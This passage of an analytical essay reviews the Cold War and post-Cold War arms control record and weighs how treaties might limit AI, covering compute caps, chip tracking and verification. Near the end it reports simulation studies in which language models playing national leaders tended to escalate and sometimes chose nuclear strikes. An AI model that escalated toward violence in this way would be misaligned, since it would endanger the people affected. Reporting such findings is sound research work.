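Data on pairs of states can exaggerate how much independent evidence there is. The CFE Treaty's 22 signatories form 231 pairs, but they all signed as a result of one negotiation. Researchers can correct their margins of error for this, but the correction doesn't add evidence from other negotiations. Volatility may also coincide with other changes that favour an agreement. For example, an economic crisis can cause riots and give a government a reason to cut military spending.

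The effect does not appear in the US-Soviet record. Eleven of the 17 limits (65%) came within three years of a new American president or Soviet party leader taking office, but so did about 66% of the period from 1947 to 1991. Nearly half of the period fell within two years of such a change, compared with only five of the 17 limits (29%).

This test is crude because it leaves out cabinet changes and unrest, and because a new leader may open talks that take longer than three years. It still suggests that forecasters should not raise their odds of an agreement much just because one rival has a new leader, since leaders change too often for that to single out the right years. Agreements can also survive a change of leader. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, lists a joint statement on strategic weapons that the superpowers issued at Vladivostok in 1974, three months after Gerald Ford replaced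 Nixon.

Elections can also make bargaining harder. *Shadow of the Polls* (2016) models negotiations with a government that voters may soon replace, where any agreement becomes the starting point for talks with its successor. The threat of replacement helps negotiations under some conditions and makes them fail under others. A study co-written by the political scientist Licht, as reported by Binghamton University, found that the danger of conflict rises when voters remove a democratic government. This finding and Vaynman's can both be true, because agreement and conflict may both become more likely when a rival's policy becomes less predictable.

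### Agreements near parity

Many analysts believe that rivals agree only when they are roughly equal. The stronger state doesn't want to give up its lead, and the weaker one doesn't want a treaty to make its inferiority permanent. Equal forces also make it easier to agree on terms, because both sides can accept the same limit.

The timing of the superpowers' agreements fits this claim. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in long-range land-based missiles around the end of 1969. The two countries signed four agreements limiting arms in the 23 years before 1970, or 0.17 a year, and 13 in the next 22 years, or 0.59 a year. Eight of the later agreements capped or cut weapons they already had, while none of the earlier ones did. But parity can't explain why they signed so few between 1979 and 1987, when neither side had a decisive lead.

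Whether rivals are at parity also depends on what a forecaster counts. When Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I, the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers. Each leader could tell his side that the deal preserved an advantage.

Rivals have also signed several agreements while one side was clearly ahead:

| Agreement | Balance at signature | Effect of the terms |
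|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States and Britain ahead of Japan | Fixed an unequal ratio of battleships |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935 | Britain far ahead | Let Germany build up to 35% of British tonnage |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | About 28,000 American warheads to 4,000 Soviet | Left the numbers alone |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union ahead in the banned missiles | Destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles |
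| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Soviet-led alliance ahead in tanks and artillery | Set equal ceilings for the two alliances |

Egel and Vaynman argue that a weaker state may accept unequal terms because the alternative is worse, citing the Treaty of Versailles and the 2015 Iran deal. Neither was a bargain between great-power rivals, so the naval treaties are better evidence. Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States in 1922 because it could not outbuild it. Germany accepted a limit in 1935 that allowed it a much larger navy than it had.

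Each side's expectations about what will happen without an agreement therefore seem to matter more than the current ratio of forces. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind but had good reason to think it could catch up, so a freeze offered it little. Japan was also behind in 1922 but had no such prospect. A forecaster who looked only at who was ahead would have treated the two cases alike.

The parity argument has a narrower version for nuclear weapons, in which each side must be confident that it could retaliate after an attack. Bonin compares pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949 and concludes that this balance is only part of the explanation. The level of hostility also matters, as does whether the two governments think about nuclear weapons in similar ways. India and Pakistan have roughly equal nuclear forces but have agreed on little beyond confidence-building measures.

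### Sharing technology with the state that is behind

A leading state might also offer its rival something in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states competing to reach a technological milestone, such as an AI system powerful enough to transform society. Research progress depends partly on chance. Advances along the way bring benefits, but some also cause accidents that harm both states. Reaching the milestone first brings a large reward and harms the other state.

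In each period, the leader can share some of its discoveries with the state that is behind, which Stafford and Trager call the laggard. In return, the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous technology. Both can then gain knowledge as fast, on average, as they would working separately, and spend less because they don't repeat each other's work. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested.

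Sharing knowledge with the laggard would work better than paying it not to race, because the knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually move so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the payments would stop. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything in advance, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager find that knowledge-sharing deals can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

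If early advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind not to compete. If early advances are valuable and the final prize is large, a deal may be possible only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The laggard has to be close enough for the leader to want a deal, but a laggard that is too close has a good chance of winning and may prefer to race.

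Parity made it easier for the superpowers to stop building more nuclear weapons because, once each could destroy the other, another hundred warheads added little. With AI, near-equality may make both sides try harder if reaching a milestone first could bring lasting dominance. Daley makes the related point that agreements to give warning of large AI training runs are most plausible when neither side is sure that a temporary lead will last.

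The historical evidence for the model is limited. Stafford and Trager's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. They note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, and they think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them. They acknowledge that alliances also played a part, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology. More importantly for great-power rivals, the treaty was not a bargain between the two superpowers, which both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

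None of the 17 superpower limits involved one side sharing advanced technology in exchange for the other's restraint. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology if the Soviet Union accepted its development. Gorbachev did not believe him, and replied that the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The offer differed slightly from the bargain in the model, but it shows how hard it may be for a leader to convince a rival that the leader's country will share its most valuable discoveries.

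### Signs that were visible before signature

A forecaster could have observed crises and changes of leader as they happened, but neither would have helped much to identify the years in which the superpowers signed arms control agreements. Parity was harder to observe. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles when it was behind. Vaynman's key condition is how sure each government was of its rival's intentions, and the evidence for that was mostly in records of private discussions that historians read decades later.

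A government dropping a demand that had blocked agreement was a better public sign that a deal was coming. Khrushchev accepted a test ban that did not cover underground tests five weeks before the foreign ministers signed one. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to American missile defences, and the INF Treaty followed just over nine months later. In May 1971 the superpowers ended a long dispute by announcing that they would negotiate limits on missile defences and offensive missiles together, and they signed both agreements a year later.

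These examples all come from successful negotiations, so they overstate how reliable the sign is. The Vladivostok statement of November 1974 settled the main ceilings for SALT II, but the superpowers took another four and a half years to sign the treaty. In November 1977 Brezhnev removed a major obstacle to a comprehensive test ban by agreeing to suspend nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, but the talks ended three years later without a treaty.

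## Failed negotiations and agreements that ended

A list of signed treaties leaves out several failed negotiations, including the comprehensive test ban talks that collapsed in 1980. It also doesn't show how many treaties have since ended. Of the 18 limits on weapons that took effect for both Washington and Moscow between 1947 and 2026, seven have ended, including every cap on the size of the two countries' forces.

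### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began in January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. In March, a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced a plan. They believed inspectors alone could not stop states from building bombs, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a weapon. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would gain a large head start if the arrangement broke down.

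Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose partly to reassure Congress, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946, adding punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

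The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that Moscow's only two bargaining cards were its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that it would have to show both at once under the plan. Gromyko's proposal had the reverse flaw, because the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

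Much of the debate was about the veto, but it probably mattered less than that suggests. Whatever the voting rules, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war.

The American monopoly also made an agreement less urgent for Washington. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the necessary industry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

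Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, after his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting control. The concession made that position easier to defend, but it is poor evidence that Stalin wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb.

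Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes was enough to make the talks fail, so a better-drafted plan would not have succeeded. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or Stalin dying in 1945. In 1947 the Soviet Union made another proposal, which the commission also rejected. A French adviser at the talks, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought this proposal closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

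The count of 16 successes in 21 superpower negotiations starts in 1947, so it excludes the Baruch Plan. Counting the plan as a failure lowers the success rate from 76% to 73%, but it affects estimates of timing more. Successful talks typically took about four years, whereas the first limit on nuclear explosions came 17 years after the Baruch Plan talks opened in June 1946.

### Anti-satellite weapons

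In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had the only working anti-satellite weapon, an interceptor that approached its target in orbit and exploded nearby. The United States offered to negotiate while it developed its own, a small missile that a fighter aircraft could launch. The two sides met three times between June 1978 and June 1979.

In three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to agreeing on a promise not to attack each other's satellites. But the Soviet delegation wanted exceptions for satellites that committed "hostile" acts and did not want to protect other countries' satellites. It also argued that the American space shuttle, which had not yet flown, could serve as an anti-satellite weapon. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to dismantle its interceptors, but American officials doubted they could verify this. Both governments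 gave priority to SALT II, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they did not arrange a fourth round.

Verification was a bigger problem here than for nuclear weapons in orbit, because a little cheating could achieve much more. A few hidden interceptors might have destroyed satellites that the United States could not quickly replace.

Both countries then showed restraint without a treaty. The Soviet Union stopped testing its interceptor in 1982, and Congress restricted further American tests after the United States destroyed one of its own satellites in 1985. No country destroyed a satellite again until China did in January 2007. The United States, India and Russia have all done so since. CNAS can reasonably call the Cold War record a success, but the restraint ended after new space powers emerged.

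### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with ten separately aimed warheads can threaten several enemy missiles in their silos, and is a tempting target because one enemy warhead could destroy all ten. Both sides therefore have more reason to fire first in a crisis. The superpowers had a chance to prevent this in April 1970, when each proposed a ban on separately aimed warheads at the SALT talks.

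Each side proposed terms that favored itself. The United States had nearly finished its tests and offered to ban testing and deployment if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. The Soviet Union, which had not begun testing such missiles, offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The United States deployed its first missiles of this kind that June, and the Soviet Union followed within five years.

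George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, but it never took effect. It would have eliminated all land-based missiles with more than one warhead and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament delayed until April 2000, partly in anger at NATO's expansion and its bombing of Serbia, and then approved it on the condition that it would take effect only if the United States approved agreements preserving the ABM Treaty. The Senate never voted on those agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

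The American and Russian legislatures both approved START II, but on different terms. The United States later cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, but it can reverse this. On a podcast recorded two days after New START expired, Jeffrey Lewis thought American submarines might also carry more warheads than before (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*).

### The Comprehensive Test Ban

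The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has failed legally but mostly succeeded in practice. The negotiations in Geneva required consensus, which India blocked. The talks ended on 9 August 1996 without agreement (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026), so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote.

That allowed the treaty to be adopted, but it still could not enter into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. The requirement was meant to make the ban universal, but in effect it gave each of the 44 a veto. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority for approval. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat undetected and that the ban would hamper work on American weapons. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, but no president has brought the treaty back to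 a Senate vote, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

As of late 2026, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) still needs nine ratifications to enter into force. Its monitoring network is already running and works better than the negotiators expected, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). However, short-notice on-site inspections, which matter for very small tests, can't begin until the treaty is in force. Early in 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out such a test in June 2020. The available seismic data could not settle the question, but inspectors at the site might have been able to.

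In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary soon denied that explosive tests were planned, and none had taken place by September 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that any new test could set off others (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

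Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. They have carried out ten known tests since, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only nuclear-armed states that have not signed it. The treaty is probably only part of the reason for the decline. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992, and a country with data from hundreds of explosions has less need to test again.

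### How long treaties have lasted

The table shows how long the limits that applied only to Washington and Moscow, or to their two alliances in Europe, lasted. It also includes the Open Skies Treaty, a confidence-building measure.

| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | 5.0 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 29.7 | United States withdrew |
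| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31.2 | United States withdrew, citing Russian breaches |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1990– | 36.0 so far | Still in force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1990– | 36.0 so far | Still in force |
| CFE Treaty | 1992–2023 | 31.0 | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15.0 | Expired |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002–2020 | 18.9 | United States withdrew, and Russia followed in 2021 |
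| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15.0 | Expired |

Excluding Open Skies, the seven limits that ended lasted a median of 15 years. Two others have survived, and both have already lasted longer than any of those seven. Including them raises the median to 29.7 years, the lifespan of the ABM Treaty.

Legal lifetimes can also mislead, because a treaty may stop restraining a party long before it ends. Russia stopped observing the CFE Treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2007, after 15 years, and suspended its participation in New START in 2023, after 12. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, believes that Russia decided around 2008, about 20 years after the INF Treaty took effect, to develop missiles that the treaty banned. Using these dates lowers the median lifetime of all nine agreements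 from 29.7 years to about 15. The lower figure is a better guide to how long limits restrain the parties, although START I lasted 15 years because its text set that term.

The seven endings came in 207 treaty-years, a rate of 3.4% a year. At that rate, a limit in force today would have about a 16% chance of ending within five years.

By contrast, all nine limits open to many countries have survived. They are the treaties on Antarctica, atmospheric testing, outer space, non-proliferation, the seabed, biological weapons, environmental warfare, certain conventional weapons and chemical weapons. None has ended in about 470 combined treaty-years, so their median life can't yet be calculated. The biological convention lasted through two decades of Soviet breaches, so survival does not prove compliance. Most of the nine also require little of the great powers, which may explain their survival better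 than the number of members does.

A third country's actions can undermine a treaty between two others. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia complained from 2005 that the INF Treaty banned missiles that its neighbours were free to build. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian cheating, but many American officials also wanted to match China's missiles.

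### Nuclear talks in 2026

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps either country's nuclear forces or missile defences. The two treaties on underground explosions remain, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

Before the treaty expired, Vladimir Putin offered to observe its main limits for another year. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the administration called for a new agreement that would include China. Lewis and Stein discussed reports of an informal deal to keep the limits for six months, but American officials denied it. By late September neither side showed signs of having deployed extra warheads or launchers, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia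 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). However, without inspections or agreed counting rules, outsiders might not notice a modest increase.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of its kind. In a joint declaration they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on arms limits, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

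The dialogue promised in the Shenzhen declaration is not entirely new, because the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held regular discussions since 2010. In 2022 they issued a joint statement with stronger language on disarmament. The declaration might lead to a confidence-building measure, but it sets no binding limits.

China refuses to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In early 2025, independent estimates put it at about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in Russia's. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it rejected the 1964 freeze.

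The United States and Russia last signed a new limit in April 2010, more than 16 years ago. If they had kept signing at the Cold War average of 0.38 new limits a year, the chance of a gap this long would be about 0.2%. Counting only from 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and the two arguably became rivals again, the chance would still be only 0.8%. The Cold War average therefore seems much too high for the current period.

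### Two explanations for the decline

Edelman argues that arms control flourished under unusual political conditions that no longer exist. The Soviet collapse removed the hostility that had made every concession look like a loss, which made deep cuts fairly easy to agree on. As late as 2002, enough goodwill remained for the United States and Russia to negotiate the Moscow Treaty quickly. Relations then soured, Russia broke its commitments, and the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons to other countries made limits on only the United States and Russia less attractive. On this view, more diplomatic effort would achieve little until the politics change.

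Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, puts more blame on governments. The nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years, and Kimball thinks Trump has wasted several chances to negotiate, including Putin's offer. Kimball notes that earlier presidents reached agreements with hostile governments, and wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while they work on a longer treaty.

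The Cold War record counts against the strongest version of Edelman's argument. The superpowers signed eight agreements limiting arms in the 1970s, when neither was collapsing and both were adding warheads. But those agreements relied mostly on satellites and other unilateral monitoring. Cuts in nuclear missiles verified by inspection began only in 1987, with Gorbachev in power, so Edelman's explanation fits them better.

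Kimball's explanation fits the end of New START well. Washington did not agree to Putin's offer to keep the old limits, although it could have done so without negotiating a new treaty. It would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check Russian compliance. The explanation fits the preceding years less well, because the United States did try to negotiate then. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered Russia talks without preconditions, but Moscow refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. China held one round of talks with American officials that November, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

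## How AI compares on the conditions that mattered

The superpowers could limit missile launchers because satellites could count them. They failed to limit anti-satellite weapons partly because ordinary spacecraft could double as weapons. AI has something in common with both cases, and how hard it would be to limit depends on what a treaty restricted. Four possible limits show the range:

- **Large training runs:** a cap on the computation, or "compute", that anyone may use to produce a new AI model.
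- **Automated AI research:** a limit on using AI systems to design and train their successors.
- **AI in nuclear command:** a rule that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons.
- **Autonomous weapons:** a ban or limit on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

### Two features of dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology largely determine how hard it is to verify limits on it. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. The harder it is to tell military and civilian uses apart, the more monitoring a treaty needs.

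Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Wide integration makes inspection riskier, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But the technology is not widely integrated, so a visit to the plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

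Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies on both features. Some changed over time, which gives 29 episodes:

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
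| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 | Cyberweapons |

States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, and in four of the other 11. The one agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. These counts include terms imposed on defeated states (three of the 16 in the second row) and deals between smaller countries, so they are not success rates for great-power rivals.

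The coding also involves judgement. Vaynman and Volpe count early satellites as easy to distinguish, citing a 1966 American report that the Soviet Union could hardly hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. Another coder could reasonably have put that case in the third row, given the Joint Chiefs' warning that year about checking individual satellites.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, while the missiles were kept in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this divergence helped make SALT I possible, independently of improvements in satellites.

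AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, and their selection rules exclude anything that only improves other weapons, which probably covers most military AI. They still predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because its purpose is hidden in code and its uses are spreading everywhere. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, although a rival would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies the framework to foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and finds that civilian and military uses are hard to separate at every stage. Computing power offers the best chance of telling them apart.

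A cap on large training runs would avoid part of this problem, because it could apply to every large run whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to check a run's size, but not whether it was military or civilian. But the cap would also restrict valuable civilian work, much as a ban on all motor vehicles would have done between the world wars.

### What chips, data centres and power use reveal

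In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task of verifying a compute limit into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

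Whether satellites can find a hidden data centre depends on its size. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

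How much this matters depends on how low the cap is. Published proposals would cap training runs at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a site would take to reach three such caps if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| H100s at the site | Visibility | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
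| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if not concealed | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles other commercial buildings | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A state would need about 80,000 chips, in one place or closely linked, to break the highest cap within a year. It could break the lowest cap in a month with 1,000 chips, in a building that satellites would probably miss. The proposals with the strictest caps are therefore by far the hardest to check.

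These estimates are rough. The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would help only if utilities cooperated, and the records are less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power 100 chips.

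Advances in distributed training, which links chips in different places, could also make small clusters useful for large training runs, as Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A treaty that exempted small data centres might then leave a large gap.

Inspectors at a known data centre would have to distinguish training from inference, the running of finished models, even though both can use the same chips. In synchronous training, the chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that an external power meter can detect this rhythm even if the operator hides the training within a declared inference workload and tries many ways of disguising it. Training that does not keep the chips in step might escape detection, and the rhythm alone would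 not identify the model being trained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The technical methods could give strong evidence, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Each state would also need to be sure that its rival had not tampered with the chips or the meters. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can punish its staff.

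### What a training limit misses

Even perfect monitoring of compute would reveal less about capability over time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in 15 months and 1,000 in about two and a half years, even if the chips themselves did not improve.

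Successful arms control talks have typically taken about four years, long enough for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall by a factor of almost 1,300. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap to cover the same capability, and satellites can't check low caps. A cap might slow this trend, because researchers also need compute to discover better methods, but it probably would not stop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models under a cap to keep improving through better data and algorithms.

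Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it run for longer. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI agents needed more computation to complete the tasks that take people longer. A government could comply with a training cap and still solve harder problems by using more computation when it runs the model.

SALT I had a similar weakness, because it limited launchers but not the missiles inside them. It was still useful, and a training cap could be too if both governments accepted that it would need frequent revision.

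### What inspectors would learn

Daley draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control verification, using the test ban talks as the main example. One is the trade-off between transparency and security. To check a declared training run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The same information could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company trains its models.

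Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A rival could combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring records to work out a laboratory's schedule. It could store the data and analyse it later with more capable AI, so the inspected state can't know how much it is giving away.

The last warning is that how much doubt to accept is a political decision. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a comprehensive test ban assumed that conditions would favour the cheater and treated any chance of success as reason enough to reject the ban.

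Daley expects these problems to reinforce each other. Governments that fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubt, and sceptics use that doubt to demand more access. Washington scaled back its own inspection demands in the INF talks, which suggests that governments can sometimes escape this cycle.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what it collected. The X-ray scanner designed for the INF Treaty did something similar for one stage of a missile. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow AI verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley wants joint technical tests to begin before governments settle their negotiating positions. The scientists who did this for the test ban took two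 decades, which is far too slow for AI.

### Value, deployment and the race between the leaders

Rivals have found it easiest to ban weapons that neither badly wanted. Both the United States and China want advanced AI, partly because it is useful for cyberattacks. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, with roughly four successful break-ins. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system. General-purpose models with these abilities also do civilian work, so limiting them would have an economic cost that limiting missiles did not.

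Governments have less reason to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Although these were only simulations, the results give even a purely selfish government a reason to keep people in charge of launch decisions.

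Armed forces want AI to sort warnings and suggest responses. The United States plans to connect nuclear command with a wider system that uses AI to help commanders decide faster. A rule requiring a human to make the final decision would allow these uses, even if a leader had only minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

AI is past the stage at which the superpowers banned weapons in Antarctica. Companies already use AI in their own research, and armed forces have autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea. A cap on training runs larger than any so far would still be early in one sense. But because both sides want the more capable models, the closer comparison is the hydrogen bomb in 1949, which the superpowers did not try to ban before they built it.

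The gap between the United States and China is small. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, whereas the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. China might welcome a cap that gave it time to catch up and refuse one that preserved the American lead. The United States would prefer the opposite. Nobody outside the two governments can say how large the gap is in nuclear command or autonomous weapons.

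Negotiation is simpler with only two leading states, but a compute limit would also need cooperation from the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Private companies lead AI development, so governments have less direct control over it than they had over the development of nuclear weapons, which they led themselves. However, companies' records and employees could also provide evidence about compliance. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more states and companies would have to join the agreement.

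AI also changes faster than earlier military technologies, and the pace has increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many tests rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

A frontier data centre takes far less time to build than a battleship did. The fastest took about four months, according to Finke, who therefore recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, so that others can react. Speed matters even more in detecting hidden training, because once a state has trained a prohibited model and copied it, detection no longer prevents anything.

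### Whether a treaty could limit AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that treating AI as a weapon to be counted and capped is a "category error". AI is a general capability, and the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with nothing for an inspector to see. What matters in the competition is computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they think none of these can be inspected or capped. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this case. That has no bearing on whether it is right.)

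They also expect China to cheat. They argue that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing the United States down.

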